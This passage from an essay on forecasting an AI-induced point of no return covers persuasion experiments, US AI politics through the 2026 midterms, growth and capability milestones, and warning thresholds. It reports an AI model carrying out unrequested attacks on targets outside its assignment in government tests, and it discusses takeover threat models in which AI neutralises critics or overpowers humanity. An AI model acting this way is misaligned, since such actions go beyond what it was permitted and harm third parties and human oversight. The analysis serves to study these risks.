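AI risk then becomes part of the conflict. Once one side demands that companies delay a dangerous model, the other side treats the demand as an enemy slogan and stops examining the reasons for it. Officials and company managers also belong to factions, or answer to people who do, so even an official who privately agrees that the model is dangerous may lose her job if she acts on that belief. At this stage, people who worry about AI can no longer convince these officials and managers, which is largely how they influence decisions.

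The shift has to reach several audiences before a group passes its point of no return. Suppose a group could cut the risk by 10 percentage points: 4 through national laws, 2 through state laws, 3 through AI companies and 1 through its own research. If the national government stops listening, the group can still cut the risk by 6 points, more than half of the original 10. If the companies also stop listening, it can cut the risk by 3 points, or perhaps less, since its research helps only if a developer uses the results.

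Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and public reasoning to get somewhat worse overall, but he did not expect people to go mad. Even a modest decline can matter when several institutions have to agree. If a safety measure needs the consent of three institutions, each with an independent 60% chance of agreeing, it has about a 22% chance of passing. If each institution's chance falls to 50%, the measure's chance falls to 12.5%.

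He also considered whether the side that is right might win more often once every side has software that argues well. He thought this possible but unlikely, because his impression was that public reasoning had got worse during a decade or so in which the internet gave everyone more information. He later said that he had no good way of measuring such things.

### Routes that don't need AI

Even without new technology, party politics could make people unwilling to reconsider their views on AI risk. Most politicians have no settled view on the issue, and many will adopt their party leaders' position. If the leaders of two parties take opposite sides, a law that needs votes from both parties becomes very hard to pass, even if most voters want it.

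Companies can also lobby against regulation. If they can get a bill postponed from one session to the next, they avoid its rules for as long as the delays continue, without having to convince anybody that AI is safe.

The people who warn about AI might also discredit themselves. They could predict disasters that don't happen, quarrel and split up, or turn out to have taken money from a fraudster. Something close to the last of these happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid a fraud and took down a charitable fund that had been paying for AI safety work. Researchers lost their grants, but the scandal evidently did not stop governments from taking up the subject. A year later, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

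### Karnofsky's objections

In forum comments in 2021 and 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Kokotajlo that he was not convinced. He imagined charting how easy it has been, since the dawn of civilisation, to get important parts of society to recognise and deal with a difficult new problem. He guessed that the line would swing up and down chaotically, and that nobody could have predicted how a given technology would move it. At any low point, he argued, someone could have announced that the point of no return had passed.

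Kokotajlo agreed about the swings but thought people could do better than give up. He argued that propaganda and censorship, which make a society less receptive to new problems, were getting cheaper and more effective, and he saw nothing comparable having the opposite effect.

Karnofsky also asked what was special about AI, since the same reasoning would have justified alarm about radio, then television, then the internet. He added that someone worried about persuasion should perhaps worry more about the recent explosion in communication channels and data than about language models that write propaganda. Kokotajlo called this a good argument. He tentatively ranked the internet and big data as most likely to transform public debate, followed by language models, then radio and television. He went further than Karnofsky, saying that most of the improvement in propaganda and censorship would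 come from things other than AI.

They also differed over how much persuasion could improve. Karnofsky expected a persuader to gain a lot from learning the basics about an audience and little from further testing. He pointed out that media companies mostly try to hold people's attention, which is easier to measure than persuasion and earns money directly. He thought most persuasion either requires total immersion, such as growing up in a sect, or gets people to do something easy, such as voting, on a matter they hardly cared about. Kokotajlo agreed that these were good points and wished there were more research on them.

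Karnofsky was right that AI has no special role, and Kokotajlo more or less conceded this. A forecaster who wants to know when people will stop listening to concerns about AI safety should therefore watch much more than AI.

The comparison with radio is less reassuring than it looks, though. Kokotajlo replied that radio had helped totalitarian movements, and an alarm raised in Germany in 1933 would have been justified. The Nazis used radio heavily and silenced their opponents, and Germans could not argue freely in public again until 1945. Radio was only one cause of this, and terror was surely a bigger one. But anyone who hoped to prevent a war by persuading the German public lost the chance to do so in 1933, six years before the war began.

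So even if Karnofsky is right that receptiveness always swings back, it may not do so in time.

### A closure of six years

Suppose people in power stop listening today and start again after C years, and the danger arrives in T years. A countermeasure that takes L years to carry out, and needs their support throughout, can still work only if

C + L ≤ T.

In this example, a closure lasts six years, with either 4 or 12 years remaining. The countermeasures below are those from the earlier example of a preventable takeover.

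| Countermeasure | Time it takes | With 4 years left | With 12 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme, adopted by developers | 7 years | Too late even without the closure | Too late by one year |
| Treaty | 4 years | Too late because of the closure | In time, with two years to spare |
| Shutdown of data centres | 1 week | Too late because of the closure | In time, with almost six years to spare |

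If people in power stop listening to concerns about AI safety for six years, starting four years before a catastrophe, they will start listening again only two years after it, assuming anyone survives. Anything that needs official support will then come too late. The world would lose its research programme but little else if the same six years began 12 years before the catastrophe.

A late closure is worse than an early one. If a six-year closure begins in year 7 of the 12, it outlasts the remaining time, so only what people did in the first seven years counts.

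Nobody knows in advance how long a closure will last. Suppose it has a one in six chance of ending each year, so that it lasts six years on average. There is then a 48% chance that it lasts more than 4 years and an 11% chance that it lasts more than 12. If there are 12 years left, a treaty has to begin by the end of year 8, and there is a 23% chance that officials are still not listening by then.

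These figures are probably a little too pessimistic, because a warning shot could end the closure, and warning shots become more likely as dangerous AI gets closer. The figures are also based on the assumption that the closure doesn't affect T. If officials who ignore warnings also help AI companies move faster, there will be less time left when they change their minds.

### What experiments have found about persuasion

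Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, supplied much of the research that Kokotajlo had wished for. They recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these people with others who had no persuasive conversation.

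Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to give facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving models information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising the argument added more than 1. This counts against the part of Kokotajlo's account in which tools persuade people by knowing them intimately.

It also casts doubt on his expectation that the factions with the most money and data would have much better tools. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model draft several replies and picked the most promising, which raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. A poor faction could afford to do the same. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

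*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. AI also moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In one test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more.

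The AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Karnofsky may be right that the gains from better technique flatten out quickly, but the AI gained extra persuasive power by making more claims.

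A closure of several years depends mostly on how long the effect lasts. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra generosity had also disappeared.

One conversation will therefore not keep a person's mind closed for six years. Somebody would have to repeat it, which is easy for a machine, but people would have to keep taking part. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people would give a campaign that much attention without being paid, and that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

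Neither set of experiments tested whether the tools make people harder to persuade, which the second step of Kokotajlo's mechanism requires. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy ended the conversation supporting it, so they were open to argument, at least on the policies the debaters chose. Safety campaigners could also use the same tools as their opponents.

The companies that supply the tools do have an advantage. They can decide which positions their models will argue for, including on whether to regulate AI companies, where they have an obvious interest. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the general worry but report no case of a company doing this.

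### Public concern rose, and the parties changed places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the percentage of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life rose and then plateaued. If the public had turned against concern about AI, that percentage should have fallen.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
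|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The total has barely moved since 2023, but the parties have changed places. Republicans were 14 points more concerned than Democrats in 2021 and are now 7 points less concerned. Most of the movement has come from the ends of the spectrum. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63%, while among conservative Republicans it fell by 14 points. (The 2025 figures come from 5,023 adults on a randomly recruited panel, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).)

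Support for AI regulation used to cross party lines. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Party made no significant difference to support once they controlled for factors such as ideology, age and income. They also found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

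The gap looked wider eighteen months later. In an October 2026 survey, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so some of the change may come from the wording.

Even so, many Republicans are still concerned about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in another October survey said AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of the 1,001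 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 preferred careful development to a race with countries like China.

The reversal gives Karnofsky some support, since anyone who said in 2022 that AI worry belonged to the right would have been wrong within four years. But the surveys also measure worries that have little to do with losing control of AI. In the Pew survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A politician could satisfy voters worried about jobs or a nearby data centre without making any AI system safer.

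### Washington from 2025 to the midterms

The White House came closest to the closure that Kokotajlo feared. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, using federal money as leverage. Many officials in both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Eichen and colleagues recount. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to find and challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties to this order as well. Florida's Republican governor said his state would keep regulating AI.

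In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI. Under its plan, states could still protect children and punish fraud but could not regulate AI development (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). This would have removed the state power that mattered most for safety, because without it a state can't require a company to test a model before training a bigger one.

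The AI companies were moving in the same direction. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI risk, but it had concluded that it could not stop alone, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

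Attitudes then began to swing back, largely because of what AI systems did. After previews of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring alarmed people about hacking, the administration reportedly considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain advanced models. One of Trump's senior advisers compared this to the approval of new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House drafted a national AI law together. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI.

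On 12 September, after the summer's hacking incidents and the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had decided that it could not stop alone. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) that Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

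Trump was not persuaded. He said a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs (Axios, September 2026), and he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax" (The Pulse of NH). In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged agreement on a federal law "almost unimaginable this year". Roll Call described a similar deadlock in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

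Yet two weeks later he signed an agreement with the heads of six technology companies (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment. But the signing ceremony suggests that the president saw some need to respond to public worry.

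### What money bought in the elections

The midterm elections of 3 November tested the lobbying route. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, opposed each other over AI regulation. Leading the Future, with money from the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry, wanted light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million.

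According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). These figures are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no record on AI. At least one candidate it backed, the new governor of Florida, later endorsed state AI laws.

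Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it put $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million to help him. The defeat angered OpenAI's employees so much that the company's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Bores's law remains in place despite his defeat. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

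By the autumn, the industry's money had become a liability. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* Democrats who won by running against the AI industry and its donors. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending may have mobilized the opposing side in some races.

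Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but not mainly because of AI. CBS News (2026) attributes the result chiefly to the economy, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Still, two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Most Republican voters, too, opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republicans, according to exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

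### Hardened or swung back?

By December 2026, public worry about AI was as high as Pew had ever measured it, and several AI companies had become more willing to talk about slowing down. Congress was also more receptive than in the summer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the June draft, was rewriting the House bill she had co-written with a Republican. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose when they use AI systems to help build new models.

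So there was no general closure, and public opinion had moved in the opposite direction to the one Kokotajlo feared. His third step, in which AI risk becomes a partisan issue, was further along. Trahan's co-author had not accepted her changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Democrats had won elections by attacking the AI industry, which gives Republicans a reason to defend it.

That matters because of the number of votes needed in Congress. A spokesman for Leading the Future told NDTV Profit that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and Democrats will have 56, so they need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone votes. A caucus of two dozen members from both parties has far too few Republicans for that.

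Trump's term ends in January 2029, a little over two years after the midterms. If he vetoes every AI safety law until then and dangerous systems arrive in 2028, federal legislation will be blocked until after they arrive. Campaigners would have to rely on the states and the companies, or on an accident frightening enough to change his mind. If the systems arrive in 2035, six years will remain after he leaves office, which is enough for a treaty that takes four years but not for a seven-year research programme that can't start without federal support. His successor might also agree with him, which is more likely if each party's view of AI risk by then depends on what the other party thinks.

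## Economic growth and AI capability as stand-ins

Nobody can look up the date of a point of no return, because the date depends on what people could still have done. Forecasters therefore often predict a stand-in, a measurable event they expect at roughly the same time. World output is a popular choice because statisticians publish it every year, so anyone can check the forecast.

A stand-in helps with planning only if the gap between it and the point of no return is fairly predictable. If the point always came two years before growth sped up, a student choosing a career could subtract two years from the forecast date of the speed-up. If it could come anywhere from ten years before to five years after, even a perfect growth forecast would be of little use to her.

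People often talk about AI "timelines" without saying which event they mean. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi distinguishes between the arrival of an AI system with particular abilities, its impact on the physical world, the point of no return, humans dropping out of AI research, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. He thinks there are good reasons to care about when each happens.

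### Two definitions based on growth

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the usual rate of about 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

Suppose annual economic growth rises to 15%, then 20%, 25% and 35%, so that output is 2.3 times what it was four years earlier. If growth then rises to 60% and 100% over the next two years, the takeoff was slow, and people had five years of extraordinary growth as a warning. The takeoff was fast if growth instead stays at 3% until the year in which output doubles.

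Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold, from 3% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable. At 30% a year, output would double in about 2.6 years. The definition is based on what the software could do, so software can qualify even while regulations keep most companies from using it.

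### Which comes first, the loss of influence or the growth?

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that economic growth is only loosely connected to the date that matters. Kokotajlo gives the example of people who told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away because AI was not yet raising growth.

He starts from the premise that faster growth would be an effect of progress in AI. Fusion power or space mining might also speed up the economy, but he thought this unlikely within about twenty years. Growth will therefore rise some time after AI acquires the abilities that raise it. (For the same reason, he compares forecasting AI from growth trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.)

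An AI-induced point of no return would be an effect of AI's abilities too, but possibly of different ones, and each ability needs time to have its effect. Suppose the abilities that raise growth arrive in year G and take a years to do so, and the dangerous abilities arrive in year P and take b years to end people's influence. The point of no return comes before growth rises if

P + b < G + a.

If the economically useful abilities arrive in 2030 and take six years to spread, growth rises in 2036. If the dangerous abilities arrive in 2032 and take one year to have an effect, the point of no return comes in 2033, three years before growth rises. But if companies can put the useful abilities to work within a year, growth rises in 2031, and people have two years of warning. Kokotajlo did not claim to know the four numbers, but he argued that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to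 explain why each arrival date plus its delay should give the same year.

He gave reasons why the loss of influence might come first. Skill in politics or war may be easier to develop than the skills needed to run a whole economy. An AI that wins by neutralising its critics could do so without designing and testing products, building factories or competing with established firms, as companies must. Regulations might keep AI out of most industries until it is powerful enough to get around them, a possibility he credited to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems to themselves.

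Price could have the same effect. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is 200 times the cost of a worker who earns $50 an hour, and if the price halved every year, the AGI would take nearly eight years to become cheaper than the worker. But the AGI can already neutralise its critics, so the point of no return passes early. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though the growth figures provided no warning of the point of no return.

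Kokotajlo also thought growth would fail as a stand-in for the point of no return whether AI's important abilities arrive together or separately. If they arrive together, AI would go from doing little of importance to doing everything well so quickly that growth would rise only after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the dangerous abilities could come before or after the useful ones.

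New technologies may even reduce growth at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring before they paid off. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gave even odds that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. He expects superhuman AI to arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. This only partly supports Kokotajlo, because growth could rise long before that spread is complete.

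### Christiano's replies

According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own post, Christiano still expected growth to rise before the point of no return, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier kinds of product. They could then use a system across the economy before anyone built a substantially better one, which lowers the value of *a* in the formula.

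They also disagreed about history. Kokotajlo argued that European domination had become hard to reverse by 1700, when world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth clearly picked up only around 1850. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150-year gap would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years.

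Christiano objected to this precedent, and Kokotajlo wrote that he took the objection seriously, but he did not repeat it in his review. One weakness is that the conquest and the later rise in growth had largely different causes. Europeans conquered with ships and guns, and growth rose later because of steam engines and factories. AI might provide the means for both at once. Kokotajlo called the analogy far from perfect and wondered what in that history would correspond to a failure of alignment.

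In a later question-and-answer session, Christiano gave Kokotajlo some rough odds, which he said he had made up on the spot. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at 25%. He gave 10% to AI enabling a small group to take over the world before it raises growth, 5% to weapons of mass destruction spreading to many actors before then, and 5% to developers hoarding their technology. The chance of at least one of these is therefore at most 45%, and Christiano doubted that most of them had to bring a point of no return before growth rose.

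He also asked who was supposed to be "returning". He thought that if people could summon unprecedented political will, it would probably not be too late until the economy was growing by more than 100% a year. Kokotajlo was thinking of a small group of people worried about AI, and others could stop listening to them while growth was still 3%. Both could therefore be right about the same future, and a growth forecast is a better stand-in for when humanity loses its last chance than for when that group does.

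Zvi reported in November 2026 that Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling of economic output first, though growth could still jump in the final months.

Growth may be more useful for setting a latest possible date. One reader suggested to Kokotajlo that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by military force alone. The point of no return would come before that, but the reader admitted that this does not show how long before.

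Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether people are alarmed, how varied the AI systems are, how many developers are at the frontier, and how strange the world has become. He conceded that these conditions have no precise resolution criteria, so forecasters can't yet use them. When the same reader asked for an alternative to growth, Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that could lead to a point of no return and finding a measure for each.

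### AI that could do remote jobs

One such measure is how much human work AI can do. *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036), and that of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, was 40 (2063).

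The question is about what AI could do, so the milestone doesn't depend on how quickly employers adopt it. AI that could do accountants' work would count even if a law required human accountants for another twenty years. The milestone therefore avoids much of the delay that makes growth a late signal.

The debate's host nevertheless called the question very far from a perfect measure of AI risk, and said he chose it because it would bring out the disagreements. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred a weaker endpoint than hers because of sociological views that she did not share. How capable AI must be before people lose their influence depends on how companies, voters and governments behave, and forecasters who agree about the technology can disagree about that behavior.

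In a comment on the debate, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would become able to overpower humanity soon after it could do 99% of remote jobs, perhaps within the same month. He thought overpowering humanity would require AI capable of original research, but not advanced robots. If he is right, the 99% milestone is a close stand-in for the ability to take over. It could still be a poor stand-in for the point of no return. Persuasion tools might ruin public debate when AI can do only a small part of remote work, and people might keep control of AI that can do nearly all of it.

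The dates have since moved closer together. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years for full automation of remote work, or around 2045. A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* found that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's typical scenario, and that Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

### The automated coder

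The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder." An AI meets this definition when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The milestone matters because AI that writes code can speed up the development of better AI long before most other businesses have changed.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

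In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple way to calculate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He expected this gain to double every five months, and the automated coder to arrive when programmers were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

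The result is sensitive to the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that the gain doubles every three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. But if AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower limit, the date moves to the spring of 2030. (He also dated the milestone from AI companies' revenue and from the length of task that AI can complete, and got similar answers.)

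The forecasts moved again in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such an AI would presumably also be an automated coder. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

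Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. This is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also not to trust the model too much.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) disputes the view of AI behind such forecasts. It cites data from OpenAI and Google showing that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research than in benchmarks, and that at OpenAI their length grew slowly between June and October. Naam's data and METR's estimate come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be correct. AI might speed up research by doing many short tasks while people still manage the long ones.

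The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That is reasonable for a forecast of what the technology could do, but nobody can say that it is too late without first determining whether people can still slow AI down.

### What has to be added to each milestone

The table includes one more milestone, "self-sufficient AI", which Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* AI systems would reach it when they could keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

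| Milestone | What else must be true before it is too late |
|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years | The AI behind the growth is unsafe, and people can no longer restrict or replace it |
| AI can do 99% of remote jobs | AI systems, or the people who own them, use this ability against everyone else, and nobody can stop them |
| Automated coder | It leads to much more capable AI, that AI is misaligned, and nobody halts the work in time |
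| Superhuman AI researcher | It is misaligned, the company lets it design its successors, and nobody intervenes |
| Self-sufficient AI | The systems act against human wishes, and people can't defeat them |

These additions can matter more than the date of the milestone. Suppose the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, with a 70% chance that it leads to far more capable AI within two years, a 50% chance that this AI is misaligned, and a 60% chance that nobody halts the work in time. The chance of passing a point of no return by this route is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%. If governments agree on a way to halt the work, and the chance that nobody does so in time drops to 20%, the overall chance falls to 7%, even though the forecast for the automated coder could be the same.

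### Warning thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

A warning threshold is a level of capability at which people have decided in advance to act. Karnofsky (2024) calls such levels tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches the level, and to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky looked for dangers that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage and that need difficult safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by capable attackers.

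A warning threshold has to come far enough before the point of no return for people to notice they have crossed the threshold, decide how to respond and put safeguards in place.

OpenAI's grades for hacking ability show how long such a gap can be. The company first treated a model as "High" on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and declared GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model on 1 September, almost seven months later. Suppose a safeguard must be ready by the time a model is Critical, and the company needs one month to decide on it and four to build it. Starting at High would leave nearly two months to spare. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would shrink to about three and a half months and the safeguard would be ready six weeks too late, so work would have to start at a lower threshold.

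When Astra crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI could still decide who would use the model and for what, which gave it a good deal of influence over the effects of a dangerous capability. On 7 August it had said it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

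However, restricting a release protects mainly against misuse by customers. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A model that behaves this way can do harm before any customer has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

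A developer can also lose the power to restrict a model if someone steals it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if a company built one soon. OpenAI's control over its customers would then have little effect on what the thief did.

Thresholds also fail if people can't agree on whether a model has crossed them. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. People can easily disagree about what counts as "dramatic", and a company that argues for three months uses up time that the threshold was supposed to provide. Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with the hardest practical test of the relevant ability,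 such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passes, the developer should assume that it may have the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

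## Forecasts of the point itself and of the catastrophe after it

A forecaster can also put a probability on the point of no return itself instead of a stand-in for it. In a comment on the essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on 18 January 2022, Kokotajlo gave "something like 20%" to the world crossing an AI-induced point of no return within five years, which means by 18 January 2027.

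The number came out of his debate with Karnofsky. Eleven days earlier, Kokotajlo had imagined that computing power and spending on AI kept growing and algorithms kept improving until 2030, and had listed six ways AI might then bring about a point of no return. For example, he gave a 65% chance that some dangerous ability, most likely persuasion, would be cheap to train because AI can learn it from quick feedback. He gave a 33% chance to a research breakthrough as big as deep learning, the method behind today's AI. If the six ways were independent, the chance of at least one working would be about 95%. Kokotajlo put it closer to 80% and said he was estimating off the cuff. His actual forecast was lower still, because the trends might not continue and he wanted to defer a little to people who disagreed with him.

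Karnofsky thought the probabilities were definitely too high and asked for a five-year figure. He said Kokotajlo should change his mind significantly if that figure was also high and nothing happened. Kokotajlo agreed that five uneventful years would be evidence against his view, but he didn't expect them to lengthen his timelines overall.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose he gave 20% to the first five years, 50% to the ten years after that, and 30% to a later date or never. If the first five years pass without a crossing, the other two figures rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the chance of a crossing within the original 15 years drops from 70% to 62.5%. But suppose AI has also advanced quickly, and such progress is twice as likely if the crossing comes in the next ten years as if it comes later or never. The 62.5% then becomes 77%, which is above the original 70%.

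He judged whether progress was fast by comparing it with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story he had written in 2021. The New Yorker later reported that much of what he predicted in it had happened before 2026, so by his own test he has little reason to lengthen his timelines.

### Did it happen?

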